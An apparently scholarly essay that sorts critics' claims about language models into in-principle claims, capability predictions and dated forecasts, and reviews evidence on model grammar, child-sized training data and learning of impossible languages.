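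An in-principle claim is that no system of a given kind could ever have some ability. A single system of that kind with the ability refutes it. A mistake in the supporting argument removes the reason for believing the claim, though it might still be true. Failures of existing models are only weak evidence for it, because it also covers models that nobody has built.

A capability prediction is about which tasks models will or won't be able to perform. When a critic predicts failure without giving a date, a model's success refutes the prediction, but failures can't fully confirm it because a later model might succeed. It still seems fair to give the critic some credit if the prediction held for years while other people expected it to be wrong.

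A dated forecast names a task and a deadline, as in "no model will translate a novel to a publisher's satisfaction before 2028". It can be judged right or wrong if people agree beforehand on who judges the task, and critics can get full credit only for claims of this kind.

Fair scoring also needs rules about wording. A claim about models trained only on text should be tested only on such models, even if an agent that runs code does the task easily. A claim hedged with "may well" should get less blame if it is wrong and less credit if it is right. If a sentence could be read as two kinds of claim, the surrounding argument should determine which kind it is. If authors later reinterpret a sentence, that shows what they think now but doesn't change the original claim.

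### Eight quotations

Most of the quotations below come from works by Chomsky, Bender and their co-authors. One is the title of a 2022 essay by Gary Marcus. The last comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), in which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved mathematically that nobody can feasibly create human-like thought by learning from data.

| Quotation | Source | Kind of claim | Where the label is disputable |
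|---|---|---|---|
| "ineradicable defects" | Chomsky and colleagues | Undated capability prediction | "Ineradicable" could make it an in-principle claim |
| "may well predict, incorrectly" (on "John is too stubborn to talk to") | Chomsky and colleagues | Undated capability prediction | The hedge leaves room for a correct answer |
| "with equal facility" (on learning possible and impossible languages) | Chomsky and colleagues | Explanatory | It depends on a premise about what models learn, which experiments can test |
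| "a priori no way to learn meaning" | Bender and Koller | In-principle | It is nearly true by definition if meaning requires intent |
| "any pure LM" (on failing to add three and five) | Bender and Koller | In-principle | It can also pass for a capability prediction, since it names a task |
| "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form" | Bender and colleagues | Undated capability prediction | The present tense may limit it to the models of 2021 |
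| "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | Marcus | Undated capability prediction | A wall could mean slower progress or none |
| "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations" | van Rooij and colleagues | In-principle | They also speak of "the next few decades or so", which is almost a date |

The surrounding argument shows that the "ineradicable defects" in Chomsky and colleagues' 2023 essay are limits on performance, inferred from a claim about explanation. They first say that programs like ChatGPT differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language, and then that "these differences place significant limitations on what these programs can do". ChatGPT's later successes are therefore relevant to the claim about defects, even though most of the essay is about explanation.

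The claim about arithmetic is much easier to score. Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and it gave wrong answers. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, a model of this kind, appeared the same year and could add small numbers. The claim was that no such model could solve the problem at all, so GPT-3's correct answers count against it even if they were memorized. The broader claim that these models can't learn meaning can still be true only if a system can get sums right without knowing what "three" means.

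Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also discusses the arithmetic example, but sorts critics' arguments by the obstacle they say models face. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, take too long to compute, be too hard to learn from a feasible amount of data, be too complex for the network to represent, or not be computation at all. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds that a surprising number of the arguments are about learning from a feasible amount of data. If so, more data and better training were especially likely to prove the critics' predictions wrong. But the scheme treats every argument as one about whether models can produce human-level language, so it has no category for purely explanatory claims.

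When Chomsky and colleagues call ChatGPT "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint", they are at least partly making a prediction, because they go on to describe the outputs to expect, such as truths mixed with falsehoods. Guerzhoy is also too charitable here, preferring to take them as saying that moral thinking isn't computation.

A numerical probability is usually easier to score than a slogan. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Marcus once put the chance that current approaches would fail to scale to artificial general intelligence at about 90 percent. Even this is hard to score without a date or an agreed test for general intelligence.

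### From how people do it to what machines can't do

Many of the critics' predictions of failure follow the same pattern:

1. People do Y by means of X.
2. Neural networks lack X.
3. Therefore, neural networks will fail at Y.

Marcus holds that people use rules with variables to generalize to unfamiliar cases. Chomsky holds that people rely on an innate grammar to understand language, including the sentence about stubborn John. To conclude that a system without these mechanisms can't do the same things, we need a further premise, that nothing can do them any other way. Studying people can't establish that premise, because it is a claim about every possible way of doing them.

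Van Rooij and colleagues use sorting to warn that behaviour doesn't reveal the procedure behind it, since a list can be sorted in many ways. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and puts it in its place among those already sorted, as card players do with a new card. This is a good reason not to infer from a network's success that it works like a mind. Although they don't use the example this way, it is an equally good reason not to predict that a network will fail because the mind works differently. Someone who knew only bubble sort might wrongly predict that a machine couldn't sort without swapping neighbours.

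When a network does Y after all, a critic can respond in three ways, and each has a cost.

The critic can say that Y doesn't need X. This saves X as a theory of people, but Y is no longer evidence for it. Griffiths and colleagues accepted this loss of evidence for symbols and for the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. The critic also needs a new argument before predicting that networks will fail at something else because they lack X.

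Another response is that the network has X after all. McCoy and colleagues' evidence of symbolic structure inside language models supports this, but a critic who uses it has to admit that training can produce X. The critic might instead say that X is in another part of the system. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a learning system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and together with a second system for geometry it reached a silver medallist's score. Marcus had recommended combining networks with rules and could fairly claim AlphaProof as an example. But the learning system still has to find the good steps, because Lean only rejects bad ones. At a minimum, the critic would have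 to limit the prediction to networks without such help.

The remaining response is that the network didn't really do Y, because it had seen the answer or the test was too easy. This is often true, and researchers can check it. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes a careful check. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. GPT-5.5 Pro came out nearly a month before OpenAI announced a disproof found by AI, so its training data couldn't have included a public one. The researchers switched off web search and had the model brainstorm, write a proof and review it. All eight attempts produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, and the proofs varied and didn't simply repeat the earlier ones. A critic who doubts a success should be able to describe a test like this and accept its result, because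 an objection that no result could change isn't a prediction.

### Can anything refute "stochastic parrots"?

Bender said in 2026 that "stochastic parrots" is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis. In a blog post on November 20, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson added a note explaining that the title was ironic because so many readers thought it belittled the models.

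The joke works only if the phrase implies something about what models can do. Calling the phrase a description doesn't settle whether it does, since a description, such as "Whales are fish," can be false.

Whether the proof counts against the phrase depends on what the phrase means. If it means that models don't intend to communicate anything, or that nobody can hold them responsible for what they write, then no theorem counts against it. But Bender and colleagues also said that models stitch words together haphazardly. Lean can reject wrong steps, but a proof of that length allows far too many of them for a haphazard process to find it. And if manipulating linguistic form is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then it is hardly a limitation to succeed only at tasks that require just that. A defender could fairly reply that the paper was about the models of 2021, which had much less training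 than Claude.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* borrows the researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for groups that share a slogan but mean different things by it. Marcus has said that the phrase "stochastic parrots" "vividly captures something real", although his own complaint about networks is different. The essay distinguishes seven claims and considers the most clearly falsifiable to be that the models' apparent competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar problems. At the other extreme, no demonstration of ability could refute the claim that models lack some non-computational ingredient such as a soul.

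A disclaimer like Bender's is fair if the author took the same position before the awkward result, as Bender and Koller did when they discounted accurate translation in advance. It is harder to defend for the phrase "stochastic parrots", because Bender and colleagues cited experiments to support that description, which a definition wouldn't need. Bender's remark in a lecture that models are right only by chance was also an empirical claim. Withdrawing such claims would be respectable, but denying that the phrase ever involved any is a retreat. If the phrase implies nothing about performance, it also can't be a reason to expect wrong answers, though lack of accountability might still be a reason not to rely on a model.

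### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Van Rooij and colleagues support their in-principle claim with a mathematical proof, which makes it easier to examine than most. They grant that human thought is a form of computation and imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia learns from examples, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. The examples come from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each pair appears. The conditions are ideal in that the data contain no errors, a suitable program exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

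The program *A* has to fit within a fixed amount of memory and satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1 percent of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as the descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

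The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies examples that pair a string of *n* zeros and ones with a single digit, also 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program always predicts the digit from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, which means, under standard assumptions, that no method can do it reliably without the time required exploding as the strings get longer. But if Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

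1. Treat the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours, and run Ingenia's method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

Since the puzzle has no efficient solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method is impossible. They infer that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", and they apply this to language, reasoning and perception as well as to the mind as a whole. To anyone who finds a system very human-like, they reply that "you are not testing it critically enough". In effect, they dismiss every success in advance, which is reasonable only to the extent that their proof is sound. Physicists look for the hidden battery in a supposed perpetual-motion machine because they have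 excellent evidence that such machines are impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the puzzle's. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the puzzle's examples, and then running it on them would reveal nothing. The proof does show, as computer scientists already knew, that no efficient method can learn every pattern that some fast program could produce.

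The proof uses no facts about people, so Guerzhoy can replace human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images. The same reasoning would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in particular cases, and a network whose design suits the structure of its data may learn quickly where a blind search would fail. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. One possible argument is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ciphers whose output nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that people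 usually need pen and paper for such work. Learning may become easy if the training data include the intermediate steps. Without those steps, failure may mean little, since nobody would fault a model for failing to predict messages encrypted with a key it had never seen.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable for Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. This doesn't follow, because Ingenia's method has to cope with arbitrary data, which may be much harder than learning from people.

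Guerzhoy has since raised a broader objection to such arguments. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the standard assumption that certain problems have no efficient solution is false. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Ingenia's project is feasible, because evolution took billions of years and didn't learn from examples of human behaviour.

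The objection about *D* seems decisive, and *Computational Brain & Behavior* has published both the proof and the objection. Guerzhoy grants that nobody has proved that learning human-like thought from data is tractable. The impossibility claim is therefore neither proven nor refuted, and van Rooij and colleagues have lost their general reason for dismissing successes they haven't examined.

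## Did the models learn grammar?

Without a general proof of impossibility, critics have to examine the models' successes one at a time. Grammar is a good place to start because linguists know what to test, but the results have depended heavily on how the models were tested.

### Comparing probabilities

The first large tests, in 2016, covered verb agreement. Tal Linzen and colleagues found that a network trained only to predict words did badly when a misleading noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Two years later another group got much better results, even with nonsense sentences like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Researchers soon applied the method to other constructions. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) lists several, including questions with "who" or "what" and words such as "ever"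 that usually need a negative context.

BLiMP, the standard collection of minimal pairs, also dates from 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that individual people choose the intended sentence roughly 90 percent of the time, and that the combined judgment of 20 people is right for 96 percent of pairs.

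Katzir and other generative linguists object that probability isn't grammaticality. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree, but explain why minimal pairs work anyway. They write the probability of a string *s* as

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*)

Here *m* is a message someone might want to express, and *g* is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if they make a mistake. The sum covers every message and both values of *g*. Suppose speakers make a mistake in a small share ε of sentences, and there are *K* equally likely mistakes. The correct version of a message is then about *K*/ε times as probable as one with a particular mistake. With 50 possible mistakes and one mistake in every 100 sentences, the ratio is 5,000. The probability of the message cancels out, so the comparison works for sentences about lettuce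 as well as keys.

When two sentences have different messages, their probabilities also reflect how likely each message is. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues therefore predicted that probability would separate unpaired sentences poorly, and confirmed this with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3. When they drew one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random, even the best of five scoring formulas ranked them correctly no more than about 75 percent of the time. On matched pairs from the same collections, the models were right about 80 percent of the time. Chomsky was right in 1957 that grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered through a list ranked by probability. But this doesn't show that a model lacks grammar, since a model with perfect grammar would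 also produce a scattered list.

The hardest tests involve constructions that people rarely use. One is across-the-board movement:

- Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?
- Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved Ann yesterday?

In the first question, Kim hated and Mary loved the same boy, so neither verb has an object after it. The second question is ungrammatical because "loved" has an object of its own. Ziv and colleagues gave models everything through "loved" and compared the probabilities of "yesterday" and "Ann" as the next word.

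Another is the parasitic gap:

- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.
- I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.

The first sentence means that John's talking to a certain person will soon annoy that person. English normally doesn't allow a gap like the one after "talking to", but the second gap, after "annoy", makes it acceptable. Filling the second gap with "you" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

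Seven of the eight models that Ziv and colleagues tested usually gave the ungrammatical version the higher probability. The exception was a small Llama model trained on about 9 trillion tokens, as much language as a child would hear in more than 800,000 years. Ziv and colleagues call their test extremely lenient, because a model passes if it gives the grammatical version even a slightly higher probability. But the test is also rather harsh, because by Hu and colleagues' reasoning the pairs are poorly matched. "Ann" and "yesterday" add different things to the message, and "loved" usually has an object after it.

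Larger models do better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* reports that GPT-4, asked to rate sentences from 1 to 5, was almost perfect on parasitic gaps in English. On across-the-board movement, it gave the expected ratings for 83 percent of the English items but only 29 percent of the Norwegian ones.

### Asking for a judgment

Linguists usually find out what speakers know by asking them whether a sentence sounds right. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) applied this method to three language models. On some tasks, the models' judgments were close to chance. The models were also biased toward "yes" and often changed their answers when asked again.

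In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested models on the same 80 sentences. They wrote a partner for each sentence to form a minimal pair, then compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on everything except sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which people had scored only 47 percent. The probabilities also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude for two versions of GPT-3.

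Hu and colleagues found problems with the original comparison too. People had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely and the researchers had classified their answers. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people, three no longer showed the bias toward "yes". GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people, but the two versions of GPT-3 stayed near chance. Some of the scoring was also questionable. Dentella and colleagues had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of their participants accepted it.

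The two versions of GPT-3 show most clearly that the methods measure different things. They did very well on the minimal pairs but scored close to chance when asked about single sentences. To answer correctly, a model must have learned both the grammar and the meaning of "grammatical", and it must give a truthful answer. A model that had learned English well but had never seen the word "grammatical" would fail. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, but a model can sometimes favor the right sentence of a pair because of a superficial clue.

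In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that Hu and colleagues had replaced judgments of single sentences with comparisons between two, although people can judge a sentence by itself. This is a fair objection to the comparisons, known as minimal pairs, but not to GPT-4's success with the original question, which was about single sentences. Not all critics of the models trust prompting. Ziv and colleagues find the results of prompting hard to interpret, and know of no reason to think that they reveal a model's own notion of correctness, if it has one.

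Partly to avoid this dispute, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, tested whether models understood simple sentences. For example, they stated that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked seven models and 400 people such questions, repeating each one, and collected 26,680 answers. The people were mostly right and seldom changed their answers, while the models as a group did no better than chance.

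The models' scores varied widely around that average. ChatGPT-4 was right 83 percent of the time and two other models 66 percent, while Google's Bard did worse than chance. Dentella and colleagues reply that even ChatGPT-4 did worse than the best participants, 51 of whom made no mistakes, but this compares one model with the top eighth of the participants. The errors were surprising in systems that could already write fluent essays. But they are poor evidence about what language models in general can understand, because the best model was far ahead of the rest and none of the seven was a reasoning model.

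Reasoning models still make some mistakes of this kind. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes 9,720 test items with nested clauses, some plausible and some not. Reasoning improved accuracy, which weakens Katzir's claim that extra time wouldn't help a model as it helps a person. But in their written steps the models sometimes chose the more sensible meaning over the one the grammar required, or withheld an answer because it was implausible.

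### Asking for an analysis

Some critics set a higher standard, asking models to analyze sentences as a linguist would. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini-high, a smaller relative of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They report that it passed some simple tests, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", but failed to generalize basic rules for how phrases fit together. The paper's title referred only to o3 when it was first posted in February 2025, but the published title refers to ChatGPT, a product whose underlying model changes every few months.

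In one question, Murphy and colleagues asked the model to pretend that "glart" could mean both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. They didn't know whether "glart" takes an object or, if it does, whether the object is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. They gave the question to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, and its response matched the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended. The response also included the caveat that the answer might change if the verb worked like Spanish "me gusta", in which the thing someone likes is the subject.

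This is a single question. Futrell and Mahowald admit they picked it because it was fanciful, and they don't recommend judging models by single prompts. The paper had also been online for a year, so the model may have seen the question in training. Still, if the original wrong answer was evidence that the model lacked a principle of grammar, the later right answer should count as some evidence to the contrary.

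Gašper Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about another reasoning model. *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), which they later updated to include newer systems, compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. According to Pohl, writing for the University of California, the team gave the models 120 complex sentences to analyze and draw as tree diagrams. The tasks included distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous sentences, identifying nested clauses and working out the sound rules of invented languages. o1 did far better than the others, and Beguš and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helped it work as a linguist does.

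These tests mainly measure whether models can do linguistics, and o1's results contradict the expectation that they couldn't. The results are weak evidence about whether models know grammar the way speakers do. A speaker like Lupyan's five-year-old can't draw a syntactic tree, and a model that can draw one may have learned how from linguistics textbooks. The invented languages are better evidence of reasoning, because no textbook contains their rules.

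### Looking inside the network

A model could pass all of these tests without representing sentence structure in any way a linguist would recognize. To test whether it represents that structure, researchers train a probe, as in the Othello experiment, but this probe converts the model's internal numbers into distances between words. They compare these distances with a standard grammatical diagram, in which links connect each word to the words it depends on. The probe is accurate if words that are few links apart also come out close together.

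Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used probes to look for something that the diagrams leave out. They compared three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three, the diagram has one link between the person eating and the verb, so a model that recorded only such links should put the two words equally far apart each time. But in Chomsky's more recent theory, speakers build sentences in stages called phases, and a completed phase is largely closed to later operations. "He ate" is a full clause with its own tense, which adds a phase boundary that the other two questions lack. Chen and Chin reasoned that words within such a unit should be closer together. In all 13 models they tested, and in most of each model's layers, the distance was shorter in "he ate"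 than in "him eat", and longer in "him to eat". The number of words in between can't explain the shorter distance, since the two words are next to each other in both "he ate" and "him eat".

To test for cause and effect, Chen and Chin then replaced a model's internal representation of the main verb, such as "think", with its representation of a verb that takes a different type of clause. They left the words of the question unchanged. If the model was tracking clause boundaries, the distance from "what" to the person eating and the distance from that person to the verb should change in opposite directions. This happened in 8 of the 13 models.

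The result suggests that networks trained on text record some of the structure that generative linguists proposed, although nobody built it in. But the differences are modest, about 5 to 20 percent of the normal distance, and five of the models didn't respond as predicted. The prediction also depends on an assumption about distances inside networks that isn't part of Chomsky's theory. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models use this information when they write, and they cite a study of 32 models in which a probe's accuracy didn't predict scores on minimal pairs. McCoy and colleagues' experiment with the clever doctor gives stronger evidence that a model uses what it represents, because changing the network's representation changed what the model did.

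### As little text as a child hears

All the strongest results come from models trained on far more text than any child hears. Children hear very roughly 50 million words by the age of five. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a fourth round, with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

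In Bazin and colleagues' review of the first three rounds and related work, the best BLiMP scores are 81 percent with 10 million words of training text and 86 percent with 100 million. That is close to the 90 percent that individual people score, but the winning models aren't much like children. The top scorer learned partly by filling in missing words with the later words in view, which no listener can do. A standard model that predicted only the next word reached 75 percent with 100 million words. Only about a tenth of the top scorer's training text was speech addressed to children, and models may go through their text ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules limit the number of words and, more recently, the number of passes, but not the amount of computation.

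BLiMP is also a poor test of the poverty of the stimulus, because much of it covers ordinary constructions that children often hear. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested four constructions that nativists have used as evidence. They trained models on text resembling what children hear and, in one condition, removed the sentences that would directly teach the right rule. The table compares the scores of a transformer and a program that predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, with 50 percent being chance.

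| Example of an error | Age at which children avoid it | Transformer, 50 million words | Word counts, 50 million words | Transformer, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 3 to 5 | 54% | 57% | 52% |
| Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | from about 3 | 72% | 61% | 82% |
| The boy said the girl likes himself. | 3 to 6 | 65% | 43% | 73% |
| Who do you wanna laugh? | 3½ to 4 | 85% | 75% | 92% |

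The direct examples were missing from the 50-million-word text but not from the larger one. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four constructions from indirect evidence. Their conclusion is convincing for the second and third, where the transformer clearly beat the word counts. It is less convincing for "wanna", where the word counts alone reached 75 percent, and the results for questions barely support it.

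Questions are the nativists' classic example. To turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question, a child must move "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Children get this right although they rarely hear sentences that would rule out the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary, "is". Futrell and Mahowald point to an experiment in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the simpler rule, but networks trained to predict the same text learned the right one. That text was artificial, however, and Yang and colleagues' transformers stayed near chance when trained on realistic text in amounts similar to what a child hears.

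Given enough text, models learn the grammar that Yang and colleagues tested. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent in every category, so a learner with that much text doesn't need an innate grammar. Bazin and colleagues are right that the BabyLM results don't show the same for a child. They are less fair in listing Futrell and Mahowald among those who think the models refute the argument for innate grammar, since Futrell and Mahowald accept that people may have innate biases.

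The models' difficulties with child-sized amounts of text don't prove nativism right either, since a child has more than text to learn from. Yang and colleagues also tried giving their models a head start. They trained one on nested brackets before training it on English, guided another with diagrams of sentence structure, and gave a third a short memory that gradually grew. These changes improved the models' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the four constructions. Nativists still have to show which innate knowledge would close the gap between models and children.

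## Can the models tell possible from impossible human languages?

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued in their 2023 essay that universal grammar limits which languages people can learn, while programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Unlike most of the essay's claims, this one led to a series of experiments, because researchers can invent an unnatural language, train a network on it and measure how quickly the network learns.

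The passage linked to a single study, *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020), in which Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The networks learned to make verbs agree with nouns even in unnatural sentence structures, such as partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mission* that this was the only experiment cited by Chomsky and like-minded linguists, who stated the claim in absolute terms. Chomsky, for example, said in a podcast that the models' inability to make the distinction "can't be modified".

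The study gave little support to that claim. ChatGPT is a transformer, not a recurrent network. "Equal facility" also refers to how easily the models learn, and a network that eventually gets agreement right in a strange language has shown only that it can learn the rule. It may have needed longer to do so than in English.

### Building an impossible language

Experimenters usually take ordinary text and apply a rule based on word positions to every sentence. The table shows three such rules applied to "The dog chased two cats around the garden yesterday".

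| Rule | Altered sentence | Natural version for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle: all nine-word sentences get the same new order | cats The garden two yesterday dog around the chased | The dog chased two cats around the garden yesterday |
| Partial reversal: everything after a randomly placed R runs backwards | The dog chased R yesterday garden the around cats two | The dog chased R two cats around the garden yesterday |
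| Counted marker: V comes three words after the verb | The dog chased two cats around V the garden yesterday | The dog chased V two cats around the garden yesterday |

The natural versions contain the same markers, so an extra symbol can't by itself make one language harder than the other.

The experimenter then trains one new network on the natural text and an identical one on the altered text, and at regular intervals measures each network's perplexity on fresh sentences in its own language. Plotted over time, the measurements form a learning curve, which falls as the network improves. Suppose the perplexities at three checkpoints are 60, 40 and 30 for English and 66, 43 and 30 for the altered language. English is lower by 6, 3 and 0, or 3 on average. The networks end up equally good, but the one trained on English learns faster.

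If the rule is reversible, a perfect predictor would show no gap, because each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence of the same length and probability. A gap therefore reveals a bias in the learner, which learns some kinds of order less easily than others. The exception is a language that shuffles each sentence at random, which destroys information, so every learner must do worse.

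### English against twelve variants

Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained GPT-2 small on the BabyLM collection of roughly 100 million words. GPT-2 small is a 2019 transformer with about 124 million weights. They made 12 altered versions of the text and trained five networks on each. In every comparison, the natural version had the lowest perplexity.

The gap varied widely. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that depended on sentence length. Shuffles within groups of three tokens were easier, and reversed text was close to English in difficulty. Kallini and colleagues describe the differences as "quite minimal" for markers placed four words or four tokens after the verb.

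They therefore tested the marker languages more closely by measuring the probability each network gave the marker at the right place. This probability was highest when the marker came directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", where S marks a singular subject. But the other networks did learn to count, and they counted tokens more successfully than whole words.

Kallini and colleagues think the bias comes from what they call information locality. In human languages, words that help predict one another tend to be close together, and a network trained to predict the next word learns nearby connections more easily. This fits the pattern of gaps, since a shuffle scatters related words across the sentence, while a complete reversal leaves neighbours next to each other.

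Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objected that the marker experiment does not test linguists' actual claim, which is that people handle distant connections much better when they are based on grammatical units than when they are based on counting. The marker is next to the verb in the natural version and four words away in the altered one, so the two versions differ in distance as well as counting. Linguists have never claimed that people struggle with distance as such. English speakers easily form questions by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, however many words come before it. The altered language also keeps all of English's ordinary rules for questions and agreement, so it has as much hierarchical structure as the natural version.

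Hunter proposed a fairer pair of languages:

- Counting: He clean the bookshelf with glee S
- Units: He clean the bookshelf S with glee

The first language puts the marker four words after the verb, and the second puts it at the end of the verb's object, however long the object is. A learner with a human-like bias should find the second language easier. Hunter's objection seems right. It doesn't affect the shuffle results, but those are less interesting because nobody doubted that scrambled text is hard to learn. Generating the second language automatically is difficult because a program has to find the end of every object, and linguists disagree about some cases.

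### Other languages and a conflicting result

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the shuffles and reversals to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that every network learned from the same content. In 11 of the languages, the natural version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made the text very slightly easier to predict, though the difference could be chance. But the networks did not separate human languages as a group from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder to predict than English shuffled in groups of three. That is a harsh test, because human languages might differ in how predictable their text is even if children learn them all equally well.

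Another of their experiments exposed a weakness in perplexity as a measure. They rearranged noun phrases into fixed orders, including some that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". GPT-2's perplexity was no higher on the unknown orders than on the common ones, and it was slightly lower on all of them than on natural text. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because real languages allow exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days", while a rule without exceptions makes text more predictable. A language can therefore have a lower perplexity without suiting the learner better. In a separate test, networks trained on the unknown orders were less consistent in preferring the order they had learned, which is closer to what a human-like bias would produce.

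In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) studied languages that are merely unusual. Languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, nearly always have prepositions. Languages that put it after the object, as Japanese does, tend to have postpositions, which follow the noun. Xu and colleagues broke five such correlations, one at a time, in English and Japanese. When the networks had to choose between two word orders, those trained on the real language did better than those trained on an altered version in all ten comparisons. Their final perplexities were mostly similar, though, and Xu and colleagues caution that mistakes by the program that rearranged the sentences may explain some or all of the differences.

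The pattern did not hold in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (October 2025) by Ziv, Lan and Chemla, who had all worked with Katzir on using models as stand-ins for theories of learning. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text in nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways and averaged the difference between the two learning curves, as in the example with 60, 40 and 30. The natural language was easier in 28 of the 54 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

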